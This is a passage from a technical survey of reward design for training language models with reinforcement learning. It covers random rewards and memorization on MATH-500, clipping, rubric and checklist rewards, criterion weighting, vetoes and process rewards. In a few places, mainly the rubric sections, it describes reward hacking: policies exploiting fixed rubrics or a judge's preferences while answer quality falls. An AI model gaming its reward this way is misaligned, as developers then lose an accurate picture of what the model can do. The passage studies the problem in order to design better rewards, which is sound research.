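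To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Because the answers are long decimals, they used a reward that gives credit for coming close. For an answer *a* and a reference *b*, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

An answer of 100.5 to a problem whose correct answer is 100 earns about 0.75. Qwen improved steadily with this reward. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and with inverted rewards, performance collapsed.

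Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found evidence inside the network that Qwen was recalling memorized answers. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen predicted the answers to MATH-500 problems more confidently but predicted the text of the problems less well. They traced the retrieval of answers to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling particular neurons there. On LiveMathBench the gains were small, and Qwen improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute those gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

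There is strong evidence that memorization contributes to Qwen's MATH-500 results. But the arithmetic experiment can't show that random rewards work only on memorized problems, because long arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in difficulty and style as well as being new.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested random rewards on puzzles that define a new mathematical operation and ask the model to apply it. They chose these puzzles because the text was unfamiliar to the models but the task was easy. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could complete any truncated puzzle from memory, yet both usually found the right answer within several attempts. Random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On harder logic puzzles, random rewards mostly had no effect or lowered scores. The researchers conclude that whether random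 rewards help depends on the model's existing skill at the task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. The pattern has exceptions, such as Qwen's gain of 8.7 points on one set of logic problems that it could hardly solve.

### Clipping, confidence and the starting checkpoint

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, using the same data as Shao and colleagues and matching settings, but got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The prompts may partly explain the difference, since Chen, Li and colleagues used the one from the training software, while Shao and colleagues used Qwen's own.

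Chen and colleagues also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part clipping added. The calculation is weaker evidence than their experiments because it compares only sizes, and a small update in a consistent direction can have more effect than a large one that averages to zero.

They tested whether the gains came instead from the policy becoming more confident. Clipping lowered the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different responses, and removing clipping raised entropy. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so increased confidence can't be the general cause.

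Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from bad rewards. Suppose *n* of the *G* rollouts in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct rollouts would together receive *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G* more than the group average. Coin tosses reduce that total, on average, by

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For a group of 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This fits the smoother training that Chen and colleagues saw in strong models. But the average loss equals the whole signal accurate rewards would have given, so the formula explains why random rewards do little damage to a strong model but not why they would improve it. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 correct rollouts as for 14.

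Chen and colleagues also found the effect in a model other than Qwen2.5-Math. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training broke down. It made similar gains with clipping. A smaller Qwen model that had probably seen the benchmark gained much less, so prior exposure to the test is not enough to produce large gains. The Llama experiment doesn't establish that exposure is unnecessary, because both the base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500.

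*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of its rollouts, using checkpoints that the developers of OLMo 2 had released from throughout its training. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. Mao and colleagues saved rollouts from each checkpoint on newly generated arithmetic word problems, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same rollouts and rewards. They repeated the training 16 times for each combination of checkpoint and rollout source.

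| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Mean gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same rollouts, so their quality can't be the whole explanation. Results also varied widely between runs. When the later checkpoint learned from the earlier one's rollouts, one run went from 13.5% to 80.0% and accounts for nearly all of the mean gain, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. A team that ran this experiment once would most likely have found little or no gain, but might by chance have reported a gain of 66 points.

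Results also depend on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs with random rewards still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. This fits Clay and colleagues' finding that random rewards helped a Qwen model only when the prompts came from a narrow mathematical set.

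### What survives

Memorization explains much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, but it can't be the only cause, since random rewards also worked on puzzles and arithmetic that the models had not seen. The evidence on clipping is conflicting, and neither greater confidence nor better rollouts fully explains the results. The explanation that fits most of the results is that some base models have abilities they don't use reliably, and almost any training that makes them settle on one approach can bring those abilities out. Mao and colleagues call this "reachability", but they define it by how much a checkpoint improves, so the term describes the improvement without explaining it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

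The reward still matters. Comparing the gains from correct and random rewards gives a rough idea of how much the content of the reward contributed.

| Model and test | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | +29.1 | +21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar puzzles | +16.0 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, logic problems | +20.2 | −0.8 |
| OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, arithmetic | +79.5 | +4.3 |

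Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain on the benchmark and model that many researchers used. In the other three rows, they produced almost none of it. The reward matters most when the policy can't already do the task, and developers pay the most to build rewards for those tasks.

An underestimated starting score can exaggerate any of these gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the standard chat template lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only restored what the model could do without the template. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the score a model gets from a few worked examples in its prompt,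 which require no training.

### What another team would need

To repeat a run and check what caused its result, another team would need the following:

- The complete reward: the code for rule-based checks, the tests, the rubrics and their weights, the judge's instructions and the weights of any learned reward model. The formula that combines them should cover what happens when a verifier crashes or returns no score.
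- The exact version and settings of every judge, with a saved set of responses and the scores it gave them. If the judge disappears, the team can use these to see how closely a replacement agrees.
- The tasks, including the rules for selecting them, and stored copies of the environments in place of links to repositories that may change.
- The checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began, and the demonstrations behind any earlier fine-tuning.
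- The training code and settings, including the group size, clipping range, prompt template, number of steps and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint.
- The result of every run, including failed ones, with at least three runs for each reward.
- The evaluation prompt, the number of attempts per task, and the untrained model's score with the best simple prompt the researchers could find.
- A control run with random rewards, results from a second family of base models, and a test written after the base model's training data was collected.

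## Rubrics: rewards written as weighted criteria

People can read a rubric to see what it rewards, but nobody can tell what a learned reward model rewards by reading its parameters. Papers use different formulas to combine the judge's marks into one number. Under GRPO, most of these differences have no effect, but clipping, a common step in these formulas, can change what the policy learns.

### From marks to a reward

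For a prompt that asks how to treat a minor burn, a rubric might give 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for suggesting a loose dressing. It might also subtract 4 for recommending butter. A response that recommends water, a dressing and butter would then score 5 + 2 − 4 = 3.

HealthBench's formula, which divides by the positive weights alone, gives

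$$\frac{5 + 2 - 4}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.3$$

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a different formula, which awards points for every fault the response avoids and divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring their signs. This response avoids no faults, so it scores

$$\frac{5 + 2 + 0}{5 + 3 + 2 + 4} = \frac{7}{14} = 0.5$$

To compare the two in general, let *S* be the points after deductions, *P* the total of the positive weights and *N* the total of the negative weights without their signs. A response that avoids every fault collects all *N* points in the second formula, and each fault takes its own weight away again. The second numerator is therefore always *S* + *N*, which gives

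$$R_1 = \frac{S}{P}, \qquad R_2 = \frac{S + N}{P + N} = \frac{P \cdot R_1 + N}{P + N}$$

For the burn prompt, *R*₂ = (10*R*₁ + 4)/14 for every response. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the added constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the multiplier, so its advantages are practically the same under both formulas. The advantages also don't depend on whether a rubric deducts 4 points for butter or awards 4 points for leaving butter out.

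The two formulas stop giving the same results when the software clips scores, meaning it replaces any score below 0 with 0. The table shows four responses to the burn prompt.

| Response | *R*₁ | *R*₂ | Advantage with either | *R*₁ clipped at 0 | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three, no butter | 1.0 | 1.00 | +1.53 | 1.0 | +1.65 |
| Water, dressing and butter | 0.3 | 0.50 | +0.19 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
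| When to see a doctor, and butter | −0.1 | 0.21 | −0.57 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Butter only | −0.4 | 0.00 | −1.14 | 0 | −0.80 |

After clipping, the policy can no longer learn that advice about seeing a doctor is better than nothing, and the second response goes from slightly encouraged to slightly discouraged. If every response in the group had scored below zero, clipping would have removed the whole training signal.

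*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the clipped weighted sum as the standard choice, and *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, also clips. Accounts of HealthBench differ. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* clips each response's score, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations. Clipping the average is harmless in a benchmark, but a developer who turns the benchmark into a reward should leave individual scores unclipped or use the second formula, which can't go below zero.

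The choice of formula also matters in GRPO variants that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, because the first formula then produces larger updates than the second on any prompt whose rubric lists faults. A rubric that lists only faults has no positive weights to divide by, so Rao and Callison-Burch start its score at 1 and subtract from there.

### Rubrics written by models

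Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Models wrote the criteria using reference answers in place of an expert's advice. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o mini as the judge.

They turned marks into rewards in two ways. One was a weighted sum, with hand-chosen weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did best overall. On HealthBench it beat a judge that gave a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms, and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%. The paper's strongest evidence for rubrics therefore comes from the method without a formula, which lacks much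 of the control that a formula offers.

A second experiment separates the benefit of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows use the single rating.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
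| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, giving it a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1, and combining the two added 12. A developer who already has good reference answers should therefore expect a smaller gain from rubrics than the headline figure suggests. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the model-written ones, which is encouraging for developers who can't afford physicians, but someone still had to supply the reference answers.

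In the main comparison, GPT-4o mini graded responses against rubrics in both training and the HealthBench test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond questions have fixed answers, so that result is less open to this objection, but the gain was much smaller.

### Checklists for everyday instructions

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied the idea to 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. To write each checklist, they collected responses from four models of different sizes, then asked a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to list the ways a response could fail and to weight each item from 0 to 100. Training with these checklists produced better policies than training with checklists written from the instruction alone.

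The same large model then scored two responses to each instruction, item by item. Each item's score was the average of 25 separate scores from 0 to 100. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a given word, the program's result made up half of the item's score. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses without generating new rollouts. They compared the result with models trained by the same method on preferences from other sources.

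| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

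The first three benchmarks test instructions with detailed requirements, and the last two compare answers to general requests with GPT-4's. Checklists were the only source that improved all five. The paper's title overstates the result, because the Skywork model did better on both general benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. A checklist drawn from an instruction covers what the user asked for, but people also like other things in an answer.

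Training with the same judge but no checklist made the policy worse on every benchmark. In one example that suggests why, the judge gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a string of garbled text in several languages. With a checklist for whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled text 0.

This judging took about 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with three hours for the training. Collecting 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the judging to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

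### Rubrics written by experts

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained on human-written criteria. They work at Surge AI, which sells such data. Their experts wrote 1,000 prompts for tasks such as business writing and scheduling and gave each prompt 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviewed every prompt.

The criteria writers also tested each criterion on the judge. They graded a reference response by hand and checked that the judge agreed, then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The writers changed the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, and the judge then gave the right verdict for both the original and the edited response.

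Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% met by a Qwen3 model about 60 times as large without this training. Its scores also rose on two benchmarks from other groups, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. The training prompts were all single messages, yet the largest gain, from 23.6% to 45.7%, was in remembering instructions over a long conversation. The researchers suggest that keeping track of 19 requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive in one message or over many.

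These are large gains from few examples, but they come from one training run. Without a second policy trained on the same prompts with model-written criteria, the experiment can't show how much the experts contributed. Mehta and colleagues compare their gain on AdvancedIF with a smaller one that another group got from generated rubrics, but acknowledge that the two groups used different models and methods.

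The reward in this experiment was the unweighted fraction of criteria met. Under an all-or-nothing reward, most GRPO groups would have contained only zeros, because a small policy would almost never meet every criterion. Even the strongest model on the public version of the benchmark in June 2026 did so on only 40.4% of tasks. Partial credit avoided this problem by giving a response that met 28 of 30 criteria a higher reward than one that met 15.

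Such a run can cost little when the rubrics already exist. Rao and Callison-Burch took 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, each with about seven expert-written criteria, and trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 80% of them, updating only a small set of added parameters. The run had 50 steps of 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 12,800 rollouts in total. Gemini 3 Flash judged them for about $12, roughly a tenth of a cent per rollout.

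The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The drop looks more like the result of unstable training or too many passes over about 320 prompts than of reward hacking, which usually makes the training score rise while quality stalls.

The best checkpoint, from halfway through training, scored 0.795 on the 81 validation prompts, up from 0.756, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The researchers chose that checkpoint because it scored highest of ten on those same prompts, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be due to chance.

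### What a developer can change

If a rubric encourages behavior a developer doesn't want, the developer can find the responsible criterion and edit it. If the judge's marks were saved, the developer can also see how the edit changes the scores of old rollouts without judging them again. Under HealthBench's formula, doubling the penalty for butter to 8 lowers the example response's score from 0.3 to −0.1, and deleting the penalty raises it to 0.7. Making the same change to a learned reward model would take new comparisons and another round of training, which might also change how the model scores responses that have nothing to do with butter.

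The marks also show where a policy is improving. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the policy improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed to meet some about content and facts. A single score would have risen without showing this difference. A developer who noticed it could add criteria about facts or give such criteria more weight.

Editing a rubric can also fix a fault that appears during training. In early experiments, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues found that their policy had started giving overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist that required the response to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

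GRPO uses only the total score, so none of this detail reaches the policy, although Mehta and colleagues write that rubrics give the optimiser targeted feedback about which parts of a task need work. A response to the burn prompt that advises only cool water earns 5 points, and so does one that leaves out the water but mentions the doctor and the dressing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loss of detail as one of two main weaknesses of rubric rewards. The other is that a fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target to exploit.

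Results on individual criteria are more useful when a model can read them. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model review scientific papers under a vague one-line instruction, graded the reviews on ten criteria, and gave the failed criteria to another model, which rewrote the instruction. One revision raised the score from 0.47 to 0.85 without reinforcement learning.

### Weights and overlapping criteria

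The reward formula requires a numerical weight for each criterion. Experts can usually agree that a correct dose matters more than a clear layout, but they find it harder to agree on whether it matters twice or ten times as much.

A medical rubric published by Gunjal and colleagues can give an overdose twice the reward of the correct dose. The question is how much bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard calculation gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, and the researchers' hand-set weights for them total 5.3. On a strict reading, a response that applies the right formula, uses the patient's data, interprets the severity correctly and then recommends the full 780 earns 2.0 points, for a reward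 of 0.38. A response that gives only "about 150" earns 1.0 point, for a reward of 0.19.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this kind of compensation by setting the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. On the bicarbonate question, the overdose would score zero, but so would the bare correct answer, because the rubric also lists the calculation as essential. Designers using this rule have to decide which criteria are essential instead of how much each should weigh. If every rollout in a group fails an essential criterion, the group provides no training signal. The full method beat answer checking alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 image-understanding benchmarks, but it also included several other changes.

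*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives weights from simpler judgments. A language model compares the criteria two at a time and decides only which is more important. A calculation then finds the weights whose ratios best fit those judgments. In one of the paper's examples, the question is the capital of France. One response correctly says Paris, and the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. Suppose the rubric has one criterion for each of these three features. With equal weights, the wrong response wins by 2/3 to 1/3. Now suppose the model judges correctness more important than either of the others. If the method takes "more important" to mean three times the weight, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct response wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If it means twice the weight, the two responses tie.

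The researchers chose the number, 2 or 3, separately for each benchmark. The method is a sensible way to rank criteria, but it does not measure how much more one matters than another. It still produced better policies than equal weights. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with the derived weights.

Other experiments found that weights hardly matter. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, a difference that may be noise. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compared weights that a judge wrote for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. The fixed set did as well or slightly better on safety, and usefulness changed by no more than a point.

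These results may be compatible. A long list of generated criteria is likely to include many trivial ones, which a careful author would have left out, and low weights reduce their effect. Under GRPO, a weight also affects training only where rollouts in a group differ on the criterion. If every rollout advises cool water, subtracting the group mean removes the 5 points for it, and would also remove 50. *Focal Reward* (2026) reports that fixed weights bring only mild improvement on criteria that a policy still often fails, and it shifts weight towards those criteria.

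Experts may also get weights wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks of professional and command-line tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, a panel of five expert characters played by GPT-5.5 tended to rate the more heavily weighted criteria as less essential. The experts may have been right and the model wrong. Most of the researchers work at Snorkel AI, which sells training data.

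When criteria in a rubric overlap, the quality they share counts for more than intended. If three criteria check in different words whether an essay makes a recommendation, the recommendation gets three times the intended weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* defines a rubric as having mutually independent criteria, but in practice criteria often overlap. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria meant to measure different things had an average correlation of about 0.60 over 210 attempts, which suggests that they measured two or three underlying qualities. Correlated criteria aren't necessarily redundant, since a capable agent tends to do well on all of them. The paper found that each of the five still affected some decisions to accept or reject a report.

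Whether to remove overlapping criteria is a matter of judgment. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has several simulated experts write criteria for the same prompt and deletes only exact duplicates, on the reasoning that a point several experts raise in different words is probably important and should count for more.

### Qualities that resist being listed

It is easier to write a criterion for something an answer should include, such as a fact or a warning, than for qualities like good proportion or a story's ability to surprise the reader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that its policies improved mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, while becoming less concise and less accurate. It also found that judges who weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model.

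Motwani and colleagues studied short fiction, where people struggle to define quality beyond saying that a story should be new and good. They trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed rubric, using the single-rating method of Gunjal and colleagues. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's stories beat the original model's only 55 to 65% of the time, and this win rate levelled off early.

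Changing how the criteria were used produced better results. The judge compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and a new criterion was added every 100 training steps, with half of the total weight on the newest. After 1,300 steps, the policy's stories won about 75% of comparisons with the original model's stories, and human readers preferred them 70.5% of the time. This suggests that a judge can compare two stories on a vague quality such as originality more reliably than it can rate that quality in a single story. It doesn't show that rubrics are useless for fiction, since the criteria were still a written list.

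## Separate rewards for qualities and for steps

Developers have tried to divide a single reward by scoring qualities such as correctness, safety and brevity separately, or by scoring the steps of a solution as well as its outcome.

### What a weighted sum trades away

Suppose a user asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and a judge scores three responses from 0 to 1 on correctness, safety and brevity, with weights in that order. Response A is accurate but long, with a weak warning. Response B is short and cautious but leaves out some facts. Response C answers correctly in one line and then suggests stopping the tablets.

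| Response | Correctness | Safety | Brevity | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | First weights, but 0 if safety is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0 |

The first set of weights ranks A above B, and the second reverses their order. With the first set, a gain of 0.1 in correctness makes up for a loss of 0.35 in safety, which is how C gets the highest score. A larger weight on safety would increase the gain in correctness needed to offset the same loss, but it wouldn't rule out the trade. A threshold would, because no amount of correctness or brevity can make up for a safety score below 0.5.

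Adjusting weights also works poorly when one quality is much easier to achieve than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. A wrong answer within the limit therefore earned as much as a correct one over it. The model learned to be brief, and its accuracy on AIME fell. Halving the weight on length hardly changed the share of AIME responses that ran over the limit. The share did not clearly rise until they cut the weight to a quarter.

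Making one reward depend on the other worked better. In the lower rows of the table, a response earned the point for length only if its answer was correct.

| Reward for length | Training method | AIME accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short and correct only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
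| Short and correct only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GRPO adds the rewards together and then normalises the total within the group. Two rollouts with totals of 0 and 2 therefore get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 1, so meeting both aims counts for no more than meeting one. GDPO, Liu and colleagues' variant of GRPO, normalises each reward first and then adds, which doubles the advantages for the totals of 0 and 2. It doesn't recover everything that GRPO loses. The researchers describe three rollouts that each total 1, where two meet one aim and the third meets the other. They write that GDPO would still produce a signal, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel.

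This method needs no new labels, since the software can already check answers and count tokens. In the study, once the reward for length depended on correctness, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses, as a developer would expect.

### A veto on confirmed faults

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, applied a veto to questions about images, where one invented detail can spoil a plausible answer. Half of the reward is for the final answer and half is for a rubric:

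$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

If the judge confirms any fault on the rubric's list, the response loses all of this credit. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. A response that answers correctly and meets the first two earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it also describes a rising line on a chart as falling, and the rubric lists that mistake, it earns 0. The rubrics give each fault a weight of −1 or −2, but the veto is the same for both.

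With a veto, a single false alarm from the judge removes a response's entire reward. If a rubric lists three faults and the judge wrongly confirms each one 2% of the time, about 6% of faultless responses get no reward. The judge in this experiment saw the response and the written criterion but not the image, so it could not tell when a criterion misdescribed the image.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It averaged 66.25 on four benchmarks of general and academic knowledge with a reward for the answer alone, and 67.74 with the blended reward. A version that also directed credit to parts of the response averaged 68.04. On seven tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic, that version averaged 62.45, compared with 61.94 for the answer-only reward, but it scored almost 3 points lower on one of the tests. The runs used different batch sizes, which could account for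 differences this small.

A developer can edit the criteria, their weights, the list of faults and the even split between answer and rubric. Each image needs its own rubric, and Gemini 3 Pro used reference answers to write all 352,938 criteria for the 50,248 training examples. Tian and colleagues did not train a policy without the veto, and their benchmarks measure accuracy, not how often a model invents visual details. The results suggest that rubrics help somewhat, but they don't show that the veto reduces invented details.

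### A hundred expert judgments

Experts can't grade every rollout, but a judge can apply criteria drawn from a small number of their judgments. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried this at the investment company Vanguard. Their policy rewrites a user's question as a search query, and a fixed search system retrieves passages. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The explanations yielded four criteria: keeping the user's meaning (with a weight of 0.35), keeping names and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean, single-line query (0.15).

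The reward combines the judge's score on these criteria with a retrieval score, which is higher when passages containing the answer appear near the top of the results. The software reduces the retrieval score by up to 80% if a rewrite drops important words or is badly formed, which makes these reductions a softer version of a veto.

| Reward | Groups whose rewards differ | Answer in the top three passages |
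|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| 1 or 0 for finding the answer | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Retrieval and rubric, rubric weight 0.15 | 44.6% | 74.0% |
| Retrieval and rubric, rubric weight 0.30 | 43.9% | 73.6% |
| Retrieval and rubric, rubric weight 0.45 | 44.1% | 73.9% |

The graded retrieval score gave GRPO far more groups to learn from than the 1-or-0 reward, but the resulting policy did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the experts' criteria improved results by about 2 points over no rewriting. The paper's headline improvement of 6 points is relative to the policy trained with the 1-or-0 reward, which had made searches worse.

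Tripling the rubric's weight changed the result by less than half a point. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't need careful tuning, which is probably right. It also means the weight gave them little control, at least over retrieval. They did not report whether a heavier weight on names and dates, for example, makes the policy keep more of them. They also trained and tested on general-knowledge questions, not financial documents, so we still don't know how useful the method is in the experts' own field.

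### Rewards for steps

A search query is a single action, so there is little doubt about what earned the reward. An agent that repairs software may take 50 actions before a test suite returns one number. According to Pan and colleagues, this sparsity makes it difficult to assign credit to individual actions. If one action breaks the code and the repair fails, GRPO discourages the 49 sound actions just as much.

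A process reward scores each step of a solution. People can supply the labels by reading solutions line by line and marking where the reasoning goes wrong. The best-known public collection of such labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that work showed that supervising steps can improve mathematical reasoning.

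Software can also estimate the labels if it can check final answers. It cuts a solution off after each step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the final answer is correct. For example, the model might finish a wrong four-step solution eight times from each step.

| Solution kept up to | Correct completions out of 8 | Estimated chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
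| Step 1 | 6 | 0.75 | – |
| Step 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Step 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |

The third step is probably the mistake, and training can discourage it without discouraging the first two. These labels don't require a human reader, but labeling this one solution took 32 extra completions. The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. A sound step can score badly because the rest of the problem is hard, and a bad step can score well if the model tends to recover from it.

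To avoid running completions throughout training, developers can train a process reward model on the labels and have it score new steps. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that this brings back the biases and loopholes of learned rewards, which an outcome reward largely avoids if the verifier is trustworthy. For a similar reason, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for R1's reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) observes that recent studies of checkable rewards almost exclusively reward the final answer. Outcome rewards also take little computation, and nobody has to decide where one step of free-form reasoning ends and the next begins.

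Clay and colleagues, whose own large gain from partial credit came from a single problem, describe earlier results with process rewards as mixed.

Palandye and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, using GRPO and the same settings each time. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution, with a penalty for using too many steps.

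| Weight on steps | Weight on the final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

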